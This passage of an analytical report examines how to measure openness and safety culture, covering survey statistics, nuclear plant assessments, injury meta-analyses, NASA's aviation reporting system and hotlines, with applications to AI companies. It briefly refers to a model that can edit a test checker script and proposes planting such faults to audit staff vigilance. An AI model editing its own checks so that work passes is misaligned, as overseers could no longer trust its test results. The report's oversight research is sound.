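If people chose at random among A options, the expected variance would be (A² − 1)/12, which is 2 on a five-point scale. Here are three invented teams of five, each rating the statement "I can raise a safety concern here" from 1 to 5:

| Answers | Average | Observed variance | r_wg |
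|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | −0.60 |

The team with one frightened member has the highest average, 4.2, but its r_wg is below zero (researchers usually report this as zero), so the average can't be treated as the team's shared view. The team's results are still worth keeping, because the person who answered 1 may be the only one who has tried to raise a concern.

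The conventional cut-off for r_wg is 0.70, but the index overstates agreement in most teams because it compares their answers with random ones, and people tend to favour the positive end of the scale. If people answering without thought chose 3, 4 or 5 equally often, the expected variance would fall from 2 to 0.67, and a team's r_wg of 0.75 would drop to 0.25. On the scale in *The Relationship between Psychological Safety and Management Team Effectiveness*, that would move the team from "strong agreement" to "lack of agreement". *Explorative and Exploitative Learning in Teams* therefore treats r_wg values based on random answers as an upper limit.

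Agreement between respondents can also be uninformative. *Common workplace safety surveys miss risks in military hierarchies* (Swedish Defence University, 2025) describes an analysis of safety surveys of military personnel by Martin Schüler, an officer and researcher. On the statement "We always discuss safety issues when they arise", respondents chose the same answer, "Applies fairly well", whatever their role, workplace or rank. Every unit would get a high agreement score (r_wg) on this statement, but the responses couldn't be used to tell open units from closed ones.

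### Scales that change from one workplace to another

The designers of a questionnaire claim that certain statements measure the same thing. Other researchers test this on new data with confirmatory factor analysis, which compares the pattern of correlations the designers expected with the one in the answers. Fit is commonly measured with the CFI and the RMSEA. The CFI should be at least 0.90 (0.95 on a stricter standard). The RMSEA measures misfit, so it should be low, below about 0.08.

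Edmondson's scale failed this test at a Japanese university hospital, with an RMSEA of 0.112 (Hata, Nitta and colleagues, 2026, *The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement*). The poor fit came from the statement about mistakes being held against you. Even after the researchers reversed its scores, answers to it correlated negatively with answers to the other six statements. Respondents may have misread it, or it may work differently in a strict hierarchy, as the researchers suggest. After they dropped it, the remaining six statements formed a single scale with an alpha of 0.84.

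Hata and colleagues removed the scale's only direct statement about what happens to people who make mistakes. Their view that this lost little of the scale's content seems too generous. Their abstract reports support for a one-factor model but does not mention the removal. *Secure Base Leadership, Organizational Dehumanization, and Psychological Safety Among Intensive Care Nurses*, which used a Spanish version, dropped a different statement, about colleagues undermining your efforts. Alpha then rose from 0.65 to 0.76.

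Both statements contain a negative idea, which often confuses respondents. Sorra and colleagues reduced the number of negatively worded items in the hospital survey to make it easier to understand. But having fewer of these items also makes a survey more vulnerable to bias from people who agree with everything. Edmondson had deliberately mixed positive and negative statements to limit that bias.

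The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire has a mixed record too. Its developers had to drop ten of the 40 items in its six scales to reach a satisfactory fit. Even then, one measure of misfit between clinical areas was 0.17, above the limit of 0.10 they had set. Olesen and colleagues found 17 validation studies in primary care, which reported between four and eight factors. Two of the studies failed to confirm the structure they tested. A German team's adaptation kept only two of the questionnaire's six themes, so the reviewers counted it as a new instrument.

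Whether a questionnaire's structure counts as confirmed depends largely on the standard researchers apply. The review lists an Italian study as having confirmed its structure with a CFI of 0.815, and a Slovenian one as having failed with a better CFI of 0.874. *Psychometric evaluation of the Persian version of Emergency Medical Services* reports that researchers in Finland judged a version for ambulance crews usable despite its imperfect fit. The Persian version fitted well. *Hospital safety culture in Australia*, a survey of veterinary staff, found good overall fit, but three of the six scales had an RMSEA above 0.10.

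Some validation studies have had better results. *Validation study of the Amharic version Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ)* reproduced the questionnaire's six themes in Ethiopian hospitals after some adjustment. The second version of the American hospital survey performed acceptably in *Patient safety culture in private hospitals in China*, which had 3,062 respondents. Olesen and colleagues conclude that the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire is valid in primary care but that users must adapt and validate it for each setting. The need to adapt and validate it seems better supported than the claim that it is valid in primary care.

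Studies that report measuring "psychological safety" do not always use the same questions. *The impact of team psychological safety, occupational coping efficacy, and job satisfaction* credits Edmondson with a 16-item scale in four parts. *The Relationship Between Well-Being and MountainTherapy in Practitioners of Mental Health Departments* also refers to Edmondson's scale, but its example item, "I feel free to be completely myself at work", is not one of her seven statements. Scores from such studies are not comparable.

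Small changes in wording can greatly affect survey scores. In 2017, the developers of the hospital survey randomly assigned staff within the same units of 44 hospitals to the old version or a redraft. Scores on the redraft averaged 17 percentage points higher. The developers then brought some of the wording closer to the original, but most items still scored higher than in the old version, by seven points on average.

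All of these studies took place outside AI companies. An AI company that replaced "patient care" with "model behaviour" in a hospital survey would in effect have a new questionnaire, so it could not safely compare its results with hospitals' results. It could still learn something by asking the same teams the same questions every year.

### Missing and misleading answers

Suppose a company has 200 staff and 120 answer its survey. Of those, 108 say they feel safe raising concerns, so the company announces that 90 per cent of its staff feel safe. If all 80 who did not answer also feel safe, the true share is 94 per cent (188 out of 200). If none of the 80 do, it is 54 per cent (108 out of 200). If they are half as likely to feel safe as those who answered, it is 72 per cent (144 out of 200).

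The gap between the lowest and highest possible figures equals the share of staff who did not answer, here 40 per cent. In the hospital trial, where 38 per cent responded, the gap was 62 points. Olesen and colleagues gave little weight to results with a response rate below 60 per cent, following a suggestion that such results represent opinions rather than a shared climate. The survey at Ruth's company, with a response rate of 60 per cent, would just meet that threshold.

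People who don't answer a survey may differ from those who do. In Edmondson's study, two of the 53 teams returned no surveys and said they were too busy. Teams that are too busy to fill in a survey may also be too busy to discuss their errors. Organisations can get more answers by handing out forms in meetings, but the extra answers may be less honest if a manager is in the room. One study in the primary care review had a 96 per cent response rate when forms were handed out in meetings, compared with 50 per cent by mail.

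Staff who doubt that a survey is anonymous have good reason to be careful. The hospital survey includes questions about a respondent's job, unit, hours and length of service, and similar answers could easily identify Ruth at her company. Edmondson marked forms by team but not by person, and most respondents sealed theirs in envelopes before company staff collected them.

Fear of answering honestly makes a survey least accurate where employees feel least safe, and it can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose 50 of 100 employees feel unsafe but only one in five of them admits it, so the survey records 90 per cent as feeling safe. A year later, only 40 feel unsafe, and 60 per cent of them now trust the company enough to say so. The score falls to 76 per cent, and an executive who looked only at the scores would conclude that the company's reforms had failed.

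Survey answers also reflect people's mood. Olesen and colleagues cite a study of healthcare workers in Singapore during the Covid-19 pandemic in which high safety scores were associated with low burnout. Perhaps a poor safety culture wears people out, but exhausted people may also give low marks to everything. Edmondson's results roughly indicate how much mood affects the answers. Psychological safety had a correlation of 0.80 with team members' ratings of how much learning their team did, but 0.60 with outside managers' ratings. Some of the difference may arise because team members answered both sets of questions in the same mood, though the managers also saw less of the teams.

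A company-wide average can hide a team whose members feel unsafe. In a company with ten teams of 20 people, for example, 19 people might feel safe in each of nine teams, but only three in the tenth. The company's score would be 87 per cent, which looks healthy. But if the tenth team tests models before release, its answers matter more than everyone else's. Publishing results by team would reveal the problem, although in a team of five it might also reveal who complained. An outside organisation can deal with this by holding the answers and publishing only what it can report without identifying anyone.

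Tying bonuses to survey scores makes these problems worse. A manager whose pay depends on the score can hold the survey in a quiet week, remind the team what is at stake or avoid prompting the unhappiest people to answer. Head office can rewrite the questions, and the 2017 hospital trial suggests this alone might be enough to hit an ambitious target. NFA advises organisations to treat results as a tool for dialogue, not as a "grade book".

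### Sending in assessors

The nuclear industry supplements surveys with visits. In 2011 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a list of nine traits of a healthy safety culture, including a questioning attitude, continuous learning, and an environment in which staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American industry's own safety body, later added decision-making as a tenth trait.

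Assessors look for evidence of each trait in several sources. Teams using the IAEA's approach interview staff individually and in groups, observe meetings and work in progress, read documents and often run a questionnaire. They first describe how people at the plant think and behave, then compare that description with the standard. This order reduces the risk that assessors notice only what is on the checklist.

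The American regulator's resident inspectors follow daily work and record weaknesses related to the traits. The regulator does not carry out a full assessment at every plant, but if a plant's safety performance deteriorates badly enough, it expects the owner to commission an independent assessment and sends inspectors to check the conclusions.

Such a team might have found out what happened to Ruth's warning, whereas a questionnaire would have recorded only that Ruth, her lead and the executive all felt comfortable raising concerns. The assessors would read in a document that any engineer can question a release, then notice that nobody below the level of manager was present in the release meeting. They could then pick the line "one checker issue, not reproduced" from a weekly summary, trace it back to the log and ask all three people what they understood by it.

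The method has its own weaknesses. People behave better when they know that visitors are coming, and managers may steer assessors towards satisfied colleagues. Assessors also rely on judgement, so two teams may disagree. Choosing interviewees at random and keeping their answers confidential reduces but does not remove these problems. At an AI company, assessors would need enough technical knowledge to see why an edited checker script matters, and few people have both that knowledge and experience of studying organisations.

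### Following warnings through the records

What people say about reporting may not match what they do. In the hospital trial, staff estimated how often colleagues report mistakes that cause no harm, and said how many events they themselves had reported in the past year. Across the 25 hospitals, the two measures were almost unrelated (correlation −0.06). Both could still be accurate, because report counts also depend on how many mistakes occur. But the result suggests checking survey answers against records of what happened to particular warnings.

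Software companies already time how long engineers take to respond when a service fails. They could also time responses to findings about risk, and record whether anyone replied, whether the report was signed and whether it changed a decision. All of these measures can be manipulated, but some versions are harder to manipulate.

| Measure | An easy way to flatter it | A version that is harder to fake |
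|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to escalation | Average only the cases that reached a decision-maker | Share of all serious findings that reached one within two days |
| Share of reports answered | Send automatic thank-you messages | Share of reporters who received a decision and a reason |
| Share of signed reports | Close the anonymous channel | Share who sign when they could easily have stayed anonymous |
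| Reports that changed a decision | Credit a report with a change already under way | Changes from a plan that managers filed before reading the report |

The average time to escalation can mislead if it includes only findings that reached an executive. Suppose engineers make ten serious findings, of which six reach an executive after one day each and four never do. The average is one day, even though only 60 per cent of the findings were escalated.

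Signed reports are some evidence of trust, because people who expect to be punished will leave their names off if they can. But a sudden increase in anonymous reports can be a good sign if they come from people who used to say nothing. The share of reports that change a decision is the closest measure of what a company wants from openness. The target should not be 100 per cent, because many reported concerns turn out to be harmless, and managers who had to act on all of them would soon discourage people from reporting doubts. If 200 serious reports in a row change nothing, however, the company should review whether its reporting system serves a purpose.

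The measures that are hardest to game use records that managers can't easily edit and cases they don't choose. For example, an outside auditor could draw 50 serious anomalies at random from the automatic logs of model tests and check how many reached someone with the power to delay a release. Managers could not improve this figure by coaching staff or deleting awkward cases from a summary. They could still improve it by sending every anomaly to executives, so the auditor would also have to check whether the executives understood what they received.

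This audit only covers anomalies that a person or program has already flagged. To measure whether people notice hazards, the auditor could plant a known fault in a test, such as a checker script that a model can edit, and record who finds it and how widely they report it. Airports test their security staff similarly by sending people through with hidden weapons. The planted faults would have to be rare and harmless, and the company would have to promise not to punish anyone who missed one. Otherwise staff would start looking for planted faults instead of real problems with the model.

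## Do organisations with better survey scores have fewer accidents?

Most researchers who study whether culture prevents harm compare survey scores with accident records across many workplaces, because following individual warnings takes a long time. Workplaces with better scores tend to have fewer accidents, but the link is modest and partly arises because accidents affect how people answer the surveys. Most of these studies also measure safety climate as a whole, of which openness is only one part.

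Researchers usually express the link between survey scores and accidents as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative correlation here means that sites with better scores tend to have fewer accidents. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, so a correlation of −0.25, which is typical of this research, accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in accidents. If both measures follow a bell curve, 58 per cent of the sites in the top half for survey scores will also be in the safer half for accidents, compared with 42 per cent of the sites in the bottom half. That difference would matter to a regulator with thousands of sites, but a single site's score is a weak guide to its accident record.

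### Injuries at work

Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, pooled the results of 90 earlier studies from factories, mines, hospitals, oil rigs and other workplaces. Individual workers who rated their workplace's safety more highly had slightly fewer accidents and injuries (a correlation of −0.14). The link was stronger for the average scores of teams or whole organisations, where the correlation was −0.39, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in accidents and injuries.

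Luck partly explains the difference. Most workers go years without an injury, whatever their managers are like, so one person's record is weak evidence of how well they are managed. Across a team of 50, the effects of luck partly cancel out, as do the effects of people's moods when they fill in the survey. Shared views may also affect a group's behaviour more than one person's opinion affects their own.

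Both figures are corrected for the unreliability of questionnaires, so they estimate the result a perfect survey would give. Without the correction, the group figure is −0.34, and a company using a real survey should expect a result closer to that.

*Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) covered a wider range of working conditions and compared industries. The job demands that mattered most differed between industries, but a supportive environment was important in all of them. That is some reason to expect a supportive environment to matter in AI companies too, although it includes much more than openness about risk.

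### Accidents also change survey answers

An injury can lower a team's safety survey scores. Suppose a machine crushes a worker's hand in March and his team fills in a safety survey in June. The team will probably give management low marks. An analyst who compares the survey with the year's injuries will then find that low scores go with more injuries, even though the injury happened before the survey.

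In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) sorted earlier studies by whether the injuries happened before or after the survey, and left out any in which the two could have overlapped. Of the 53 results they collected, 42 came from studies that counted injuries from before the survey. Most of the researchers who ran those studies had nevertheless presented them as evidence about the effect of safety climate on injuries.

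| Comparison | Samples | People or groups | Average correlation | Corrected for unreliable surveys | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues: individuals | 27 | 27,639 people | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.17 to −0.11 |
| Christian and colleagues: groups | 13 | 421 groups | −0.34 | −0.39 | −0.48 to −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues: injuries first, individuals | 32 | 16,011 people | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.19 to −0.11 |
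| Beus and colleagues: injuries first, groups | 10 | 251 groups | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.41 to −0.10 |
| Beus and colleagues: survey first, groups | 11 | 448 groups | −0.22 | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.07 |

(The intervals from Christian and colleagues are for the corrected figures, and those from Beus and colleagues are for the uncorrected ones.)

For groups, injuries predicted later climate scores (−0.29) about as well as climate scores predicted later injuries (−0.24). Beus and colleagues conclude that injuries are the better predictor, but they call the difference very small, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke, which combined individuals and groups, found that climate scores predicted later injuries (−0.33) better than injuries predicted later climate scores (−0.22). These results suggest that influence runs in both directions, but they don't establish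 which direction is stronger.

Surveying climate before counting injuries does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose that groups' injuries in one year correlate at 0.6 with their injuries in the next, because some work is more dangerous. Suppose also that injuries lower climate scores, which produces the −0.29 in the table. Climate scores will then correlate at about −0.17 with the next year's injuries (0.6 × −0.29), even if climate has no effect on injuries. That would be most of the −0.24 that Beus and colleagues found. A better study would compare later injuries in groups with similar injury records but different climate scores.

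The correlation also varies widely around these averages. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the setting, so a better score may go with slightly more injuries in some workplaces.

Surveys also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. The length of the period accounted for 39 per cent of the differences between the 11 results. Perhaps the safety climate had changed by the time the later injuries happened. If so, a survey at an AI company that doubles its staff in a year may go out of date quickly.

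### Sixty-three nuclear plants

Catastrophes are too rare for a frontier AI company to learn much about preventing them by counting them. Nuclear plants have the same difficulty, so they keep records of less serious problems. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, compared 11 such records with survey scores from 63 American nuclear sites, 97 per cent of those in operation.

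In the summer of 2010, 2,876 employees and contractors gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. The final survey had 60 statements in nine groups, including management commitment, training and willingness to raise concerns. Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average score with its records for 2010 and, separately, for 2011. An asterisk marks a correlation that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no real link.

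| Record | Whole survey, 2010 | Whole survey, 2011 | Willingness to raise concerns, 2010 | Willingness to raise concerns, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* | −0.29* | −0.31* |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* | −0.16 | −0.38* |
| Inspection findings with a wider cause | −0.39* | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.03 |
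| Findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| Recurring problems that worried the regulator | −0.23 | −0.26* | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Level of extra oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* | −0.31* | −0.24 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* | −0.22 | −0.36* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 | −0.37* | −0.16 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* | −0.08 | −0.23 |
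| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 | −0.04 | −0.21 |

The overall survey score was significantly linked to three records in both years: unplanned shutdowns, chemical impurities, and findings about identifying and fixing problems. The rate of accidents to workers was the only record with no significant link to the overall score in either year. This makes it harder to generalise from injury studies to other kinds of harm, because a plant's injury record and its record on running the reactor may depend on different things.

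Morrow and colleagues say that survey scores tended to correlate more strongly with the same year's records than with the following year's. That isn't true of the overall score, whose simple average correlation with the 11 records was −0.26 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. The individual correlations changed a good deal between the two years, as we would expect with only 63 sites.

Some of the 11 records also overlap. Two kinds of inspection finding are subsets of a third, and the recurring problems are repeated inspection findings. Inspectors link findings to wider causes partly to detect plant-wide weaknesses, so these records and the survey may be two measures of the same culture. Shutdowns and chemical impurities are better evidence because they depend much less on anyone's opinion of the plant.

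Complaints to the regulator are harder to interpret, because making one is a way of speaking up. Morrow and colleagues suggest that employees complain to the regulator when they lose confidence in the plant's own procedures. This would explain why sites with better scores had fewer complaints in 2011, but a site where everyone is frightened might also have few complaints. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* (2006), a study for the regulator, allowed for influence in both directions. It used records of human performance to predict how free staff felt to raise concerns, then used complaints to predict human performance.

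Morrow and colleagues entered all nine groups of statements into one equation, which explained 52 per cent of the variation in complaints in 2010. But with only 63 sites, nine sets of random numbers would explain about 15 per cent on average. The standard adjustment for this lowers the figure to 43 per cent, which is still high. The figure for shutdowns drops from 24 to 12 per cent. The researchers warn that a single survey can't show that culture causes performance.

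### Harm to patients

Patients, like users of an AI system, can be hurt by mistakes that have no consequences for the person who made them. Hofmann and Mark (2006) measured safety climate, including open and constructive responses to errors, in a random national sample of hospitals. Better scores predicted fewer medication errors, fewer urinary tract infections, fewer back injuries to nurses and more satisfied patients. The infection result is the most persuasive, because infections are usually discovered whether or not a nurse reports a mistake.

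Safety climate was more strongly linked to medication errors and back injuries in hospital units whose patients had more complex conditions. This is possibly because staff can do routine work by following written procedures, whereas complex work depends on them telling each other what they have noticed. The hospital result doesn't establish this explanation, but if it is right, openness should matter a great deal in testing new AI models.

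Other hospital studies give weaker support. According to Morrow and colleagues, Neal and Griffin followed hospital staff for five years and found that a better climate in a work group predicted more motivation to work safely, which led to safer behaviour. They also found that safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents the following year, but the climate score itself did not. The study of 25 children's healthcare organisations mentioned earlier also had mixed results.

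The direct link between climate and accidents may often be weak because climate affects accidents through behaviour. Christian and colleagues pooled results for individuals and found that climate had a correlation of 0.49 with safe behaviour, which had a correlation of −0.31 with accidents. If climate works only through behaviour, its correlation with accidents should be about −0.15 (0.49 × −0.31), close to the −0.14 they found. A company may therefore see its staff behave more carefully long before it can detect any change in accidents.

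### Speaking up on its own

Few studies separate openness from the rest of safety climate, and their results conflict. Beus and colleagues split the surveys by topic and found that groups with better scores on safety reporting later had fewer injuries, with a corrected correlation of −0.30. The correlation was the same for management commitment to safety, the strongest predictor among the other topics. But the result for reporting comes from only three samples covering 139 groups, compared with ten samples covering 431 groups for management commitment.

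The published 95 per cent interval for reporting, −0.33 to −0.20 before correction, is also too narrow, because the results from the three samples happened to be closer together than expected by chance. An interval calculated in the usual way from the 139 groups is roughly −0.42 to −0.10, which still excludes zero.

Groups with better scores on safety communication later had slightly *more* injuries. The corrected correlation was 0.19, from four samples with 96 groups, and the interval before correction ran from −0.09 to 0.45. This could easily be chance. Or dangerous work may lead groups both to talk about safety more often and to have more injuries.

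At the nuclear plants, scores on willingness to raise concerns were somewhat less closely related to safety outcomes than scores on the whole survey. They were significant in 6 of 22 comparisons, against 13 for the whole survey, and the average correlation was −0.21, against −0.26. But the two scores had a correlation of 0.87, so sites where people felt free to speak were mostly the sites that scored well on everything. 63 sites are too few to tell whether willingness to speak has any benefit beyond that of good management in general.

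Another part of the survey, which Morrow and colleagues call questioning attitude, may be more useful. It includes the statement that staff "promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety". It averaged −0.29 across the 22 comparisons, slightly better than the whole survey. Statements about personal responsibility, such as one's own duty to raise concerns, predicted little. Almost everybody agreed with them, and the average score was 6.54 out of 7. AI companies would probably learn more by asking engineers what their colleagues do when they find a problem than by asking whether they would speak up themselves.

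### What could distort the results

When the same person rates both her workplace and its results, her mood can affect both answers, as may have happened in Edmondson's study. This same-source bias does not seem to explain the link between climate and injuries. If it did, climate scores should match workers' own accounts of their injuries better than official records. Christian and colleagues found the opposite. For groups, the correlation was −0.42 with medical or regulatory records and −0.21 with workers' own accounts, although only two samples used the latter. The link between climate and safe behaviour is more doubtful, because in studies of individuals, researchers nearly always asked the same person about both.

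Official injury records are also incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. For example, an open factory with 60 injuries would record 48 if its workers reported 80 per cent of them. A factory with 90 injuries would record only 30 if its workers were afraid and reported a third. This kind of under-reporting tends to hide the benefits of openness, so the true link may be stronger than the published one. An unplanned shutdown at a nuclear plant would be much harder to hide than an injury.

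Differences in how dangerous jobs are push the results in the other direction. Many climate surveys ask how risky the job is, and a roofer will say that his job is risky however careful his employer is. Roofers also get hurt more often than clerks, so these questions make the link between climate and injuries look stronger than it is. Beus and colleagues found questions about job risk in half of the surveys that asked about things other than safety climate. In groups, past injuries had a correlation of −0.47 with answers about job risk, compared with −0.29 for climate as a whole, though the job-risk figure comes from only 28 groups. The studies that ran the survey first asked few questions about anything other than safety climate, so this problem probably had little effect on their correlation of −0.24.

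Journals may also prefer studies that find a statistically significant correlation. With 40 sites, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.31 to be significant. If the true correlation is −0.25, only about a third of such studies will reach that level, and those that do will average about −0.4. A reader who saw only those studies would think the link much stronger than it is. Beus and colleagues reduced this risk by including unpublished dissertations and conference papers, but they can't have found every unpublished study.

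### Comparing a dozen AI companies

Suppose someone surveys the staff of 12 AI companies, counts each company's serious incidents over the following year and finds a correlation of −0.25 between openness scores and incidents. The 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.72 to 0.38, so openness might prevent a great deal of harm, or more open companies might have more incidents. With 40 companies, the same correlation would have an interval of −0.52 to 0.07, which still includes zero.

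A correlation among 12 companies has to be stronger than about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant, and hardly any correlations in this research are that strong. If the true correlation is −0.25, a study of 12 companies has only about a 12 per cent chance of finding a significant link. It has a 22 per cent chance of finding that companies with better scores have more incidents. Researchers would need about 120 companies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the link.

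Mearns and colleagues studied 13 offshore oil and gas installations. According to Morrow and colleagues, installations with better safety climate scores tended to have fewer accidents, but none of the links was statistically significant. The study was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

Comparing AI companies raises problems beyond the sample. A company with a hundred times as many users will probably have more incidents, and one that searches its logs more thoroughly will find more. Each company also decides for itself what to call an incident. Comparing culture scores with incident counts across companies would therefore provide very weak evidence of whether the two are related.

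Comparing teams would be more informative than comparing companies. With ten teams from each of the 12 companies, a correlation of −0.25 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.41 to −0.07 if the teams were independent. The real interval would be wider, because teams in the same company share executives, tools and deadlines. Researchers would also have to account for the work each team does, since a team that tests models for dangerous abilities will see more alarming behaviour than one that designs the billing page. They would also need each team's incident record from before the survey, to check whether a low score simply reflected earlier incidents.

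## What incident reports and internal hotlines show

A team may have a bad incident record because it reports its mistakes more honestly. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises a 1996 hospital study by Amy Edmondson, who later designed the questionnaire on psychological safety. Units whose staff thought most highly of their nurse manager had more recorded drug errors, although Edmondson had expected well-led units to make fewer.

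The study covered eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting each unit daily and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have done so. The rate they found ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, a tenfold difference between units. Edmondson also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied. Units with higher error rates tended to have higher ratings for the nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of 0.74) and for the unit's performance (0.76).

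Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report mistakes. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse in a strict unit who had made a mistake said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old". Coaching also correlated more strongly with errors known only from voluntary reports (0.79) than with errors that investigators also found in the charts (0.31), which supports Edmondson's explanation.

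With only eight units, the 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.07 to 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson also could not tell whether the open units made fewer errors, because she had no count of undetected errors. In a larger hospital study, described earlier, Hofmann and Mark found fewer medication errors where the safety climate was better. The direction of the result probably depends on whether hospitals differ more in how many errors they make or in how many they report.

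### The same number of reports from safer and more dangerous teams

Suppose Team A has 20 safety events in a year and reports 80 per cent of them, while Team B has 40 and reports 20 per cent. A manager who sees only the 16 reports from A and the 8 from B will think that B is twice as safe, although it has twice as many events. B then introduces a reform that makes its work safer and its staff more willing to report.

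| | Events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Team B before the reform | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Team B after the reform | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| Team B if its work had become more dangerous instead | 90 | 20% | 18 |

After the reform, B's events fall by a quarter, but its reports more than double because staff report three times the share of events they did before (0.75 × 3 = 2.25). The manager would also receive 18 reports if staff still reported the old share and events had risen to 90.

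People who run incident reporting systems tend to treat both rises and falls in reports as good news. Switzerland's aviation regulator, FOCA, received 14,972 incident reports in 2025 and attributes the rise since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture. In the same year, reports to a programme for American charter operators fell. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* calls this an encouraging sign that safety measures are working, though the foundation promises to check for "reporting fatigue". Both readings may be right, but the counts aren't enough to confirm either. The foundation was more cautious in its *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026), which says that its reports are good for directing attention but can't yet be used to measure how much risk has changed.

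### How American aviation collects reports

The best-known reporting system grew out of a plane crash in December 1974, when the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, D.C. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

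The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme the next year. It soon recognised that pilots would be reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so it asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how it works:

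1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in aviation fills in a form about something unsafe. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip at the top.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. Two analysts read every other report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They may phone the reporter to ask for details.
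4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It removes anything else that could identify people and eventually destroys the original report.
5. If the report describes a hazard that someone should fix, NASA sends an anonymous alert to whoever has the power to fix it. Urgent problems go out as bulletins and less urgent ones as notices, and NASA discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call.

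Analysts also put selected reports into a public database, and NASA publishes extracts in a newsletter.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern crimes or accidents. It also offers limited immunity to people whose mistakes it discovers in other ways, such as from radar. It may still record that a pilot broke a rule, but will not fine her or suspend her licence if she filed a report within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has no other violation in the past five years. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots who turn out to be unqualified. This policy is close to Reason's just culture. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the reporting system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

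Ruth had nothing like this. The person who received her report was also responsible for the test setup it criticised.

### Has the system prevented accidents?

NASA cites specific fixes that followed alerts. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could misread in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two charts showed the same holding pattern in different directions and arranged to correct them. NASA says the reports also contributed to larger changes, such as the 1981 rule against distracting conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight.

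These examples show that reports lead to action, but not how many accidents the action prevented. NASA itself calls the number "unknowable". The system has covered the whole United States since it began, so there is no comparable group of American airlines without it to compare against. Aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved over the same fifty years, partly because of the reports and partly for other reasons.

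We can't settle the matter by counting reports either. The number rose from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, but air traffic has also grown, and people can now report online. The immunity also affects what people report, since a pilot has most to gain from filing when she thinks the FAA already knows what she did. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports.

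American railways offer a slightly better test, because only some of them have adopted a system modelled on NASA's. In an early trial, trains moved 31 per cent more cars between incidents after managers made changes in response to reports, according to Progressive Railroading's *USDOT notes close call reporting system, R&D strides in rail industry* (2012). That means 24 per cent fewer incidents for the same traffic. Disciplinary cases also fell by more than 90 per cent. Staff who fear punishment less should report more incidents, so concealment is unlikely to explain the fall in incidents. But the railway may have been improving anyway, or its managers may have taken more care because they were part of a trial. Safety+Health's *'Close call' reporting system improves safety for railroads* reports a drop of about 15 per cent in derailments at one of the four companies that tried the system.

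### Hotline reports, fines and lawsuits

Company hotlines mostly collect complaints about misconduct, such as theft, harassment and false accounting. Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. They counted a company's system as more active if staff filed more reports with more detail and managers reviewed more of them. Companies with more active systems faced fewer major lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. They also received fewer and smaller government fines, according to Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*.

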